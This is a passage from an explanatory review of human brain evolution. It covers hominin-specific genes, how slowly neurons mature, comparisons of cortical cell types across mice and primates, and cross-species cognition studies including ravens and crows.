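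*Developmental gene expression patterns driving species-specific cortical features* reports that the gene *JUNB* is active in progenitors in humans but only in neurons in mice, and that it affects when neurons form and how many there are. Comparisons with mice can reveal such mechanisms without showing that they arose in hominins.

### Slow neurons

Human neurons also take a long time to mature. Song and colleagues report that both the neurons and the myelin around nerve fibres continue to mature into the third decade of life. Daniele Linaro and colleagues (2019) transplanted human cortical neurons into newborn mice and found that the neurons still needed months to mature, so much of the slow pace must come from within the neurons themselves.

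Some of this slowness is probably specific to humans. In *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans than in apes* (2021), Maria Schörnig and colleagues used the same method to turn stem cells from humans, chimpanzees and bonobos into neurons. The ape neurons became active sooner, and their neurites, the fibres that young neurons extend, were longer in total during the first two weeks. The human neurons later became similarly complex.

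Metabolism seems to be one reason human neurons mature slowly. In *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development* (2023), Ryohei Iwata and colleagues found that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, were less active in young human neurons than in mouse ones. Increasing mitochondrial activity made the human neurons mature faster.

*SRGAP2C* is the best example of a human-specific gene that slows development. It is a shortened copy of *SRGAP2A*, and its protein blocks the original gene's protein. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* reports that *SRGAP2C* delays the maturation of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which neurons receive many of their signals, and increases their number. Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues (2024) reduced the activity of *SRGAP2C* and its sister copy *SRGAP2B* in human neurons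 transplanted into mice, and synapses developed much faster.

Slow maturation could leave more time for experience to shape the brain, which fits the part of the scaling view that attributes human learning to longer training. However, slower maturation does not necessarily lead to more learning. To test whether it does, researchers would need to change only the pace of maturation and then measure learning, but *SRGAP2C* also changes the number of synapses.

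### More connections

In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (2021), Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues traced the inputs to upper-layer neurons in mice with *SRGAP2C*. The extra inputs came from both nearby and distant cortical neurons. So the gene increased some kinds of connection more than others, but it did not create a pathway that mice normally lack.

*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* tested the same gene in primates. Synapses and myelin matured later in these monkeys, as expected, but the fetuses also had more deep-layer neurons. Earlier work had given little reason to think the gene affected neuron production. A single gene can evidently change both the timing of brain development and the number of neurons, and its effects in mice do not fully predict its effects in a primate.

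Yin Shen's group looked for effects of HARs on young neurons. Gadye summarizes their study in *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*. They reduced the activity of each of 20 HARs in human and chimpanzee neurons. Some of these HARs controlled genes differently in the two species. *So Fragile, So Human* reports that one HAR variant raised the activity of the gene *SOCS2* and increased neurite growth in human neurons.

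AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How Evolving DNA Powers Human Brain Development* (2025) adds that the human neurons grew several neurites each, while the chimpanzee neurons grew only one. Adding human HARs made the chimpanzee neurons grow many more. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) presents such changes as an advantage in brain development. But neurites in a dish have not yet formed connections, and Schörnig and colleagues found more total neurite growth in young ape neurons than in human ones. The results could both be right, since the number of neurites and their total length are different measures. Together, though, they do not show that neurite growth is generally greater in human neurons.

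Gene activity can also differ between species because the surrounding cells differ. In *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation*, Song, Carter and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by fusing human and chimpanzee stem cells. Each fused cell contains both genomes, so a difference in activity between the human and chimpanzee copies of a gene must come from the DNA near it. They found such a difference in *POU3F2*, which influences many synaptic genes and how neurons fire.

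Many human-specific gene duplications have had no functional test. *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution* used a complete human genome to find 213 families of such genes. These families included 362 genes that were active in the brain and present in every modern genome tested. The researchers then disabled the zebrafish versions of nine genes and introduced human copies into larvae. *GPR89B* slightly enlarged the brain, and *FRMPD2B* altered signalling at synapses. Zebrafish allow quick comparisons but have no neocortex.

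### Learning and behaviour

Few of these experiments measured what an animal could learn or do. Fetal marmosets, organoids and neurons in a dish cannot provide that information, and most of the work on *NOTCH2NL* and *ZEB2* stopped at cells and tissue. Liu and colleagues recorded brain activity in the HARE5 mice and found that cortical regions worked more independently of one another, but this is not a measure of learning. The main exceptions are:

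| Change | Animal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B* added | Mouse | More flexible memory |
| *SRGAP2C* added | Mouse | Better learning of a sensory discrimination |
| *SRGAP2C* added | Monkey | More flexible use of the hands |
| Human version of *FOXP2* | Mouse | Changed calls and faster learning in some tasks |
| Human version of *NOVA1* | Mouse | Changed calls |
| HAR123 removed | Mouse | Poorer cognitive flexibility |

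HAR123 is an enhancer that promotes the formation of neural progenitors. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* shows that mice need it for normal flexibility, the ability to adjust when a rule changes. But removing the enhancer does not test whether the human version works better than the chimpanzee version.

*NOVA1* controls how cells splice, or join together, pieces of RNA from many genes. Its protein in modern humans differs by one amino acid from the Neanderthal and Denisovan version. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, gave mice the modern human version. This changed how RNA from some genes linked to vocalisation was spliced, and both pups and adults called differently.

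In an earlier study, published in 2021, Cleber Trujillo and colleagues put the archaic version of *NOVA1* into human organoids and reported that they developed more slowly and had a rougher surface. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues argued that accidental deletions during gene editing might have caused these effects, which Trujillo's team disputed. The mouse result does not depend on organoids, but mouse calls are largely innate, whereas children learn their words. A change in the calls may therefore have nothing to do with learning a language.

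The tests of learning are more relevant, but a better score does not show that a gene helped make humans different from chimpanzees. Mice with human *SERPINA3* also had a folded cortex and did better on cognitive tests, according to *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice*, but humans share that gene with chimpanzees.

### The search for new circuit designs

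No experiment has shown that a hominin genetic change makes neurons connect to a target they do not reach in apes. *SRGAP2C* comes closest, because it favours inputs from within the cortex. Researchers have not looked thoroughly for new connections, so this absence is not good evidence against the new-structure view.

Zirong Gu and colleagues, in *Control of species-dependent cortico-motoneuronal connections underlying manual dexterity* (2017), studied fibres that run directly from the motor cortex to the neurons that control muscles. Young mice have these connections but lose most of them as they grow. Mice without the gene *PlexA1* in the motor cortex kept the connections and handled food more skilfully. In higher primates, the gene is much less active in the motor cortex, partly because of changes in the DNA that controls it. A change in gene activity can therefore preserve a connection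 that other mammals lose, though this change probably arose long before hominins.

Most experiments on hominin genes could not have detected anything similar. Researchers often chose genes because they were active in progenitors. For example, Florio, Heide and colleagues (2018) found 15 human-specific genes this way in *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors*. Song and colleagues note that large-scale searches have mostly tested one change at a time, measuring its effect on enhancer activity or cell division. A new circuit might need several changes together, and might form only after birth in a brain with human targets for its fibres.

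Suppose that a tenth of important hominin changes altered which neurons connect. If researchers test ten changes but trace connections for only two, they will find no such changes about 81 per cent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The failure to find new circuit designs is therefore weak evidence that hominins did not evolve them. Tracing connections in adult primates with human versions of genes that guide nerve fibres would be a better test, but it raises the same concerns about suffering that kept the *ARHGAP11B* marmosets from being born.

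## Cell types in mouse, macaque and human cortex

Experiments on single genes cannot show the combined effect of all the genetic changes in hominins. Researchers can see more of it by listing the types of cell in the human brain and checking whether other animals have them too. If hominins evolved many new components, some would probably be types of neuron that apes lack. Comparisons of hundreds of thousands of cells have found a few candidates, but none is clearly a type of cortical neuron that only humans have.

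### From frozen tissue to a list of types

In these comparisons, a cell type is a group of cells with similar gene activity. A cell copies each active gene into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes are active. In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019) used single-nucleus RNA sequencing to classify cells in the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain involved in understanding language. They sequenced RNA from nuclei because whole living cells are hard to extract from human brain tissue, while nuclei survive freezing.

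1. They cut the tissue into thin slices, stained the slices so that the cortical layers showed, and separated the layers.
2. They extracted the nuclei with detergent, as in the isotropic fractionator.
3. They marked neurons with the NeuN antibody. A machine then sorted single nuclei into separate tubes, about nine from neurons for each one from another kind of cell.
4. They copied the RNA in each tube into DNA, multiplied the copies and sequenced them. Many later studies label the RNA from each nucleus with a DNA barcode instead, so that they can sequence thousands of nuclei together.
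5. Software assigned each sequence to a gene, which turned every nucleus into a list of counts. The typical neuron had RNA from about 9,000 genes.
6. Software grouped nuclei with similar lists and then repeatedly split the groups. The researchers kept two groups apart only if at least 30 genes differed between them and at least one gene was active in one group and mostly silent in the other.

The researchers defined 75 cell types from 15,928 nuclei: 24 types of excitatory neurons, 45 of inhibitory neurons (which quieten other neurons) and 6 of other cells. The total depends partly on how much cells had to differ to count as separate types. Some types merged when the researchers required them to differ in whether four genes were on or off, instead of one.

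A type can also escape notice because it is rare. Hodge and colleagues estimated that they needed 16 nuclei to tell two very similar types apart. To be 95 per cent sure of catching that many from a type that makes up a fraction f of all neurons, they had to sample about

28 / f nuclei.

Detecting a type that makes up 0.2 per cent of neurons takes a sample of 14,000 neurons, roughly the number collected. A type ten times rarer would take 140,000.

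### Matching types across species

Nuclei grouped by their raw counts cluster by species first and by type second, which makes human and mouse types hard to match. For example, a gene might have a count of 50 in type A and 60 in type B in humans, but 5 and 6 in mice. The two human types then look much more alike than the human and mouse versions of type A, even though type B has 20 per cent more than type A in both species.

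Alignment software therefore looks for sets of genes that rise and fall together in both species, and rescales the data so that these patterns match. Researchers then group all the nuclei again. If a human type and a mouse type end up in the same group, researchers call them homologous, meaning that both probably descend from one type in a common ancestor.

In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023) also trained a program on the cell types in one species and used it to identify the same types in another. They counted two types as a match if each was the other's best match, or if the program ranked cells of the right type above cells of the nearest neighbouring type more than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This threshold is low, so matches between fine types are less secure than matches between broad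 groups, although a different method supported the same set of matches.

### How the grain changes the answer

Jorstad and colleagues sampled the middle temporal gyrus in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, rhesus macaques and marmosets. At a coarse level of classification, all five species had the same 24 subclasses of cell. At the finest level, the researchers found 151 groups in humans, 109 in chimpanzees, 116 in gorillas, 120 in macaques and 104 in marmosets. They could combine these groups into 57 types shared by all five species, but only eight of the 57 matched a single fine group in every species. Most of the others covered between 2 and 10 fine groups.

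The 151 human groups do not show that humans have more cell types than chimpanzees. Jorstad and colleagues took extra human samples from layer 5, and they warn that differences in method and reference genome quality could also have raised the human total. Finer sampling nearly always finds more groups. Hodge and colleagues found one very common type of excitatory neuron in layers 2 and 3, whose gene activity varied continuously. With about ten times as many human nuclei, Jorstad and colleagues split the same type into eight, although continuous variation has no natural boundaries. The variation itself is real, since *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* (2021) reports that the average cross-section of human cell bodies doubles from layer 2 to deep layer 3, while in mice it stays the same.

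Three other large comparisons covered different regions or cell types. In *Innovations present in the primate interneuron repertoire* (2020), Fenna Krienen and colleagues compared interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory cells with local connections. In *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (2021), Trygve Bakken and colleagues studied the area that controls movement. In *Molecular and cellular evolution of the primate dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2022), Shaojie Ma and colleagues studied the upper side of the prefrontal cortex.

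| Study | Region | Species | Nuclei | Types found | Types matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge and colleagues | Middle temporal gyrus, against two mouse areas | Human, mouse | 15,928 (human) | 75 in humans | 37 groups, 7 of them one-to-one |
| Krienen and colleagues | Interneurons from several regions | Human, macaque, marmoset, mouse, ferret | 188,776 | Not comparable | Nearly all, with one exception in the striatum |
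| Bakken and colleagues | Primary motor cortex | Human, marmoset, mouse | Over 450,000 | 127 in humans, 94 in marmosets, 116 in mice | 45 |
| Ma and colleagues | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Human, chimpanzee, macaque, marmoset | Over 600,000 | 114 altogether | 109 |
| Jorstad and colleagues | Middle temporal gyrus | Human, chimpanzee, gorilla, macaque, marmoset | Over 570,000 | 104 to 151 per species | 57, 8 of them one-to-one |

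Each team chose how finely to classify cells, so the last column does not rank species by similarity. One-to-one matches made up 7 of 37 groups (19 per cent) between humans and mice, but 8 of 57 (14 per cent) among the primates. The primate share is lower, even though chimpanzees are closer to us than mice are, because the primate study divided cells into finer types and required a match in five species at once. A claim that humans share a certain percentage of their cell types with another animal therefore means little unless it gives the level of classification.

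Hodge and colleagues found every major class of cell in both humans and mice, although the two lineages separated at least 65 million years ago. Three rare mouse types had no human match. One is found mostly in white matter, which the human samples barely covered, and another is extremely scarce in adult human cortex. The third, a neuron that sends signals to the midbrain, resembled two of the human cell nuclei sampled, so a larger sample might well contain it. Besides the similarities in RNA, Bakken and colleagues found the same pattern in chemical marks on the DNA and in how tightly cells pack it.

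### Candidates for new types

The best-known candidate for a cell type found only in primates is an interneuron in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Krienen and colleagues found interneurons there that use the gene *TAC3*. They made up about 30 per cent of striatal interneurons in humans and marmosets, but the mice and ferrets in the study seemed to have none. *The development and evolution of inhibitory neurons in primate cerebrum* (2022) traced them to the embryo, where two classes of young neuron in macaques correspond to one in mice. As late as 2023, *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* described the type as specific to primates.

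Studies of more species have contradicted most of that claim. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026) reports *TAC3* interneurons in bats, though they are less common than in primates. *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* found the same developmental class in pigs and ferrets, where some of the cells also migrate to the cortex. Mice may have a version too. *Interneuron diversity in the human dorsal striatum* (Garma, Harder and colleagues, 2023) found that human *TAC3* cells share important features with a mouse type named after another gene, *Th*. Most likely, an old cell type became more common in primates and changed its gene activity in mice.

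Krienen and colleagues also found that ivy cells, which researchers knew from the mouse hippocampus, are common throughout the primate cortex. By Hodge and colleagues' counts, inhibitory neurons with the corresponding gene signature make up 5.6 per cent of the total in the human middle temporal gyrus, against 1.4 per cent in the matching mouse area. Marmosets and macaques also have plenty of ivy cells, so their presence in the cortex did not begin with hominins.

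Some human cortical neurons make tyrosine hydroxylase (TH), an enzyme that cells need to produce the signalling chemical dopamine. Jorstad and colleagues found one type of these neurons in all five primates they studied, including chimpanzees and gorillas, but its *TH* gene was active only in humans, macaques and marmosets. This type is therefore not new in humans, although earlier studies had suggested it was because they found no TH-making neurons in the cortex of chimpanzees or gorillas. Either the gene became inactive separately in chimpanzees and gorillas, or it became inactive in a common ancestor and active again in humans.

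Ma and colleagues reported that five of their 114 cell types were missing from at least one species. They found one type, a kind of microglia (the brain's immune cells), only in humans, and another only in humans and chimpanzees. Microglia readily change their gene activity when tissue is diseased or damaged, so the human-only group may be a temporary state that the ape samples happened to lack. Even a truly new type of immune cell would be an unlikely basis for language or reasoning, though microglia do help prune synapses.

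Anatomists have proposed other candidates based on their shape. Rosehip neurons, small inhibitory cells with bushy fibres, were first found in layer 1 of the human cortex. Hodge and colleagues found their gene signature in every layer and placed them in a subclass that mice also have. Von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, seemed unique to humans and great apes until anatomists found them in whales and elephants. *Transcriptomic evidence that von Economo neurons are regionally specialized extratelencephalic-projecting excitatory neurons* (2020) groups them with neurons that carry signals out of the cortex, which mice also have.

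An adult atlas would miss any cell type that exists only while the brain is forming. *Temporal transcriptomic dynamics in developing macaque neocortex* (2024) combined data from macaque, human and mouse embryos and fetuses, and all the major cell types matched across the three species. Li Wang and colleagues, in *Molecular and cellular dynamics of the developing human neocortex* (2025), described a human progenitor that can produce inhibitory neurons and two kinds of glial cell. Their atlas covers only humans, so it cannot show whether apes have this progenitor. Yuan Gao and colleagues reported in *Continuous cell-type diversification in mouse visual cortex development* (2025) that mouse cell types keep diverging after birth, including around the time the eyes open. Fine types in an adult may therefore depend partly on development after birth, which makes them weaker evidence of innate structure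 than the broad classes.

### Different proportions

The same cell types can occur in very different proportions across species. Inhibitory neurons make up 15 to 20 per cent of cortical neurons in rodents and 25 to 34 per cent in primates, according to *Developmental dynamics of marmoset prefrontal cortical SST and PV interneuron networks highlight primate-specific features* (2025). These neurons come mainly from two swellings in the embryonic brain, which supply 68 and 31 per cent of them in mice, and 50 and 44 per cent in humans.

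Brain size alone may explain one of the largest shifts. Some layer 5 neurons send fibres to targets below the cortex. They account for about 20 per cent of the excitatory neurons in that layer in mice but only about 1 per cent in humans. Hodge and colleagues point out that the human cortex is about 1,200 times as large as the mouse's, while the regions these neurons reach are only about 60 times as large. If the number of such neurons keeps pace with their targets and the rest of the layer grows with the cortex, their ratio to the other neurons should fall by a factor of

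1,200 / 60 = 20.

In mice the ratio is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing this by 20 gives 0.0125, or a share of about 1.2 per cent, which is very close to the human figure. This change would require no new instruction about this type of neuron.

Jorstad and colleagues found cell types in nearly the same proportions and layers in three great apes: humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Marmosets differed more, with shares of three neuron subclasses up to five times as large. Most of the changes in proportion that separate human cortex from mouse cortex must therefore be older than hominins.

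### Different gene activity

Gene activity within the shared types has changed much more. Hodge and colleagues compared 14,553 genes and found that the activity of two thirds had diverged between humans and mice in at least one matched group. Even the genes that identify a type can differ. Chandelier cells, inhibitory neurons that act on the place where another neuron starts its signal, are identified by *Vipr2* in mice and by *COL15A1* and *NOG* in humans. The cell types that have receptors for serotonin, a chemical that many psychiatric drugs act on, differ so much that a drug might act on different neurons in the two species.

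Hominin changes are a small part of this. In each of the 57 cell types that Jorstad and colleagues defined, 1 to 8 per cent of the active genes were more or less active in humans than in the other four primates, typically by a factor of about four. Still, chimpanzee neurons resembled gorilla neurons more than human ones, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. Gene activity in neurons therefore seems to have changed faster on the human lineage. Differences in diet, age or tissue handling between human donors and captive apes could exaggerate the effect.

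Many of the human changes affect synapses, but synaptic genes changed in the other primates too. The combination of which genes changed in which cells may be unique to humans. Ephrins are surface molecules that help cells recognise each other and form synapses. In humans, for example, some ephrins changed in a group of inhibitory neurons, and their receptors changed in the deep excitatory neurons that form circuits with that group. If those changes altered which cells connect, or how strongly, a human circuit could differ from an ape's without any new type of neuron.

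Jorstad and colleagues found a possible cause for the reduced activity of *PTPRG*, a gene that helps to organise synapses. It is less active in humans than in other primates in one type of layer 5 neuron and three other types. The human form of a nearby human accelerated region (HAR) is a weaker switch than the chimpanzee form. One changed DNA letter removes a site where the protein TWIST1 could attach, and TWIST1 is plentiful in the layer 5 type but not in the other three. That single change may therefore have altered synapses in one kind of neuron without affecting the others. The evidence is circumstantial because the team did not edit the letter in a living neuron. HARs and human-specific deletions lie near an unusually high share of the genes whose activity changed in humans, but some evidence suggests that they also cluster near genes that changed in other primates.

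Glia, the supporting cells, diverged faster than neurons in every primate. In astrocytes, which help to build and regulate synapses, 1,189 genes had human-specific activity, compared with 787 for chimpanzees and 617 for gorillas. Human glia are also arranged differently from those of mice. In *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse*, Fang, Xia and colleagues (2022) mapped cells in intact slices and found that the layers corresponded well between the two species, but that neurons and non-neuronal cells lay close together more often in humans. Counting neurons would not reveal these differences, though nobody has shown that the differences improve learning.

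### A fast-changing common neuron

In *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, Starr and Fraser (2025) reanalysed three of these data sets and found that common types of neuron change more slowly than rare ones. Between humans and marmosets, the correlation between how common a subclass is and how far its gene activity has diverged was −0.84 in the temporal cortex, −0.76 in the prefrontal cortex and −0.73 in the motor cortex, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. They suggest that a harmful change in a common type of neuron affects more of the brain, so selection is more likely to remove it.

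Comparison with gorillas showed which changes happened on the human branch and which on the chimpanzee branch. The correlation between how common a subclass is and how fast its gene activity changed was −0.77 on the chimpanzee branch, but only −0.19 on the human branch. The main exceptions were the excitatory neurons of layers 2 and 3 that connect cortical areas with each other. They are the most common subclass in the cortex, yet they changed unusually fast in humans. Selection for new levels of gene activity is a more likely reason than selection no longer weeding out changes. If selection had stopped weeding out changes, these neurons should vary a lot from person to person, but among 25 people they varied least of all the subclasses.

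Many genes with strong links to autism are less active in these neurons in humans than in chimpanzees. To rule out effects of diet or age, Starr and Fraser used organoids grown from fused human and chimpanzee cells, in which both copies of a gene share the same surroundings. They focused on autism-linked genes whose activity had shifted in the same direction in brain tissue and in organoids. The human copy was less active in 27 of the 32 genes that had changed on the human branch, compared with 9 of the 19 that had changed on the chimpanzee branch, which is about what chance would give. This is fairly good evidence that selection lowered the activity of a whole group of genes. Starr and Fraser also propose that the change made autism more common in humans, which is much more speculative, since nobody can measure how common autism would be in chimpanzees.

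Where the change happened matters more for the three views. It happened in neurons that carry signals between cortical areas, which are a natural place to look for differences in how humans combine information. The change still counts as tuning, because macaques, marmosets and even mice have the same subclass of neurons.

### How old the types are

The lineages of mammals and birds separated about 305 million years ago, so cell types that both groups share are probably at least that old. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared chickens with mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025). Birds shared most types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals. Excitatory neurons were similar in and around the hippocampus but had diverged in most other regions. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues reached a compatible result by comparing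 enhancers, the DNA switches that control genes, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025). The enhancers of inhibitory neurons and glia were very similar in birds and mammals, while those of excitatory neurons ranged from similar to quite different.

Many excitatory types in the neocortex therefore probably took their present form in early mammals, and some distinctions between them evolved later. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compared the visual cortex of mice and opossums, which are marsupials, and found that upper-layer excitatory neurons differed more sharply from deep-layer ones in mice. The overall design of the cortex has remained stable, though. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*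 (Mahon, 2024) finds that marsupials and placental mammals have much the same types of pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cells, connected in similar circuits.

These cell types are ancient, which fits both the scaling view and the inherited-structure view, because a cortex made of ancient cell types could have many inherited priors or few.

Birds also show that similar abilities do not require the same cell types. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the formation of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar work in birds and mammals, but their neurons arise at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, so a similar design seems to have evolved twice. Species with similar cell types can presumably differ in their abilities too.

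### Same types, different wiring

A list of cell types can miss changes in long-range connections, as the middle temporal gyrus shows. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) used diffusion MRI to compare these connections in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The middle temporal gyrus differed most, mainly because the arcuate fasciculus extends further in humans, a change that probably matters for language. Jorstad and colleagues sampled the same gyrus and found nearly the same cell types, proportions and layers in humans as in chimpanzees and gorillas.

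Sequencing nuclei destroys the fibres that would show which cells connect. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (2021) classified cell types but traced their inputs and outputs only in mice. Of the 57 shared primate types, 50 are neurons. Each of these could connect to any of the 50, including itself, which allows 2,500 kinds of connection within the gyrus alone. Hominins could have strengthened, weakened or added some of these connections while keeping every cell type.

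Shared cell types are therefore evidence against only some versions of the new-structure view. It now looks unlikely that hominins evolved many new kinds of neuron, each for a special mental skill, at least in the regions researchers have sampled. But shared cell types barely weaken the theory that language depends on a few altered connections or a modified learning rule. The ephrin changes are a reasonable place to start testing that theory, because researchers already know which two groups of neurons to examine for altered connections.

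## Comparisons of animal and human cognition

Cell atlases describe which cells a brain contains, but researchers can measure what the brain can do only through behaviour. If ability rises steadily with brain size across species, humans may simply be at the far end of a primate trend. If humans are far ahead in only one kind of task, hominins probably evolved something specific in addition to a larger brain.

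### Brain size and problem solving in primates

An animal can fail a test because it is frightened, dislikes the reward or handles the equipment badly, so one task is poor evidence of ability. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) therefore combined many tasks in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* A quirk of the equipment might explain why one kind of monkey beats another on one task, but it is unlikely to explain wins on eight unrelated tasks. If the two kinds were equally able, the chance that a given one would win on all eight is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256.

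The researchers gathered published experiments on 24 genera of non-human primates, covering nine kinds of problem and 30 procedures. In one procedure, chimpanzees and macaques had to work a piece of food off a bent wire, sometimes by pushing it away first. In another, animals had to see which of several crossed strings led to food. They pooled results only when the procedures were nearly identical, and left out infants and tasks without rewards.

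Some genera did better than others overall, with great apes ahead of the other groups, and no genus stood out on just one kind of problem. In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates* (2007), Deaner and other colleagues compared these overall scores with several measures of brain size and found that absolute size predicted them best. But the scores come from rankings, so they show which genera did better but not by how much, and some ranks depend on only a few animals.

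Deaner said in a Grand Valley State University press release that some correction for body size is probably needed, because otherwise elephants and whales should be smarter than people.

### One task, many species

In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave a few simple tasks to many species. They tested 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 primates and seven birds, on two tasks:

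- In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. Reaching straight for the visible food counts as an error.
- In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A. It then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. Searching anywhere else counts as an error.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across the species. Brain size relative to body size helped predict success only within primates, and less well than absolute volume did.

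Critics doubt that the tasks measured self-control. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offers that choice. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) praised the size of the data set but argued that the conclusion gives no insight into how self-control evolved.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, add that each animal had only one trial on the A-not-B task. For a species with ten animals and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 16 percentage points, so rankings on this task are very rough. An animal could also fail by searching a third container, between A and B, that never held food, which is different from failing to break a habit.

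The trend may not extend much beyond monkeys and apes either. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance on the A-not-B task. It also cites MacLean's finding that scores rose with brain size among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not detectably among other mammals (p = 0.71).

### Crows, parrots and neuron numbers

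Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The ravens made no errors in 50 trials. The table combines some of the scores with neuron counts for the cortex or, in birds, the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain. The bird counts come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), in which Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues applied the isotropic fractionator to 28 species.

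| Species | Brain volume | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Cylinder task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 6 to 7 billion | 100% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 cm³ | 1.7 billion | 80% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 cm³ | 1.1 billion | 96% |
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 1.2 billion | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 0.5 billion | 97% |

Chappell (2016) explains in *Bird brains* that Olkowicz and colleagues found about twice as many neurons in songbird and parrot brains as in primate brains of the same mass. Birds also have more of their neurons in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports ratios calculated from the same data: parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, songbirds have about one, and mammals have only 0.26.

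Neuron number explains the birds' success much better than brain volume does. A chimpanzee's brain is 25 times as large as a raven's but has only five or six times as many neurons in the relevant region. Neuron number does not explain all of the birds' success, however, since jackdaws beat macaques with less than a third as many neurons. The task is also too easy to rank the best performers, because a species far more able than ravens would get the same score of 100 per cent.

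Experience also affects performance on the cylinder task. Four of the seven bird species in MacLean's study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were learning about transparent surfaces, whereas the crows had seen such surfaces since they were young. Parrots have at least as many pallial neurons as crows and are good at waiting for a larger reward, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) found that four parrot species did much worse than crows on the task. Either the number of neurons does not determine motor self-regulation or the task is a bad measure of it.

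A wider set of tasks gives a better comparison. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted a set of tests designed for apes and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. The ravens matched adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, causes and social skills, but not on tracking objects in space. The sample was tiny, and one bird dropped out. The people who tested the ravens had also raised them, which probably helped the birds on the social tasks.

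These results suggest that comparable abilities do not depend on a mammalian brain layout. The bird pallium has no six-layered cortex. According to *NSF Workshop Report* (2025), its neurons sit in dense clusters, though parts of it have columns and layers of a kind. Birds also have a region that works much like the prefrontal cortex but evolved separately. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more pallial neurons invented more new behaviours. This favours the scaling view's emphasis on neuron number.

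But Pika also found that the ravens already had nearly all their skills at four months, which leaves little time for learning from scratch. A very general learner should need longer, so ravens probably begin with useful priors about objects and other animals.

### Brain volume and test scores among people

People with larger brains do somewhat better on intelligence tests on average, as we would expect if more neurons bring more ability. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave a figure in the mid-0.20s.

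Earlier estimates vary with the sample and the tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019) cites a correlation of 0.24 from about 8,000 people, 0.31 when only healthy adults are included, and up to 0.39 in studies with better tests. Its own figure, from a single large sample, is 0.28.

A correlation of 0.24 means that one measure statistically accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other (0.24 squared). Brain size varies far less among people than it does between species, so this low figure does not show that brain size hardly matters or that its tripling in hominins was unimportant.

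Suppose a difference of one standard deviation in brain size changes test scores by 0.24 standard deviations, and everything else together contributes a spread of 0.97. The correlation is then

0.24 / √(0.24² + 0.97²) = 0.24.

Now take a group of species whose brain sizes vary ten times as widely, and leave the effect of size and all the other influences unchanged. The correlation becomes

2.4 / √(2.4² + 0.97²) = 0.93.

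So the same modest effect can look negligible within a species and overwhelming between species.

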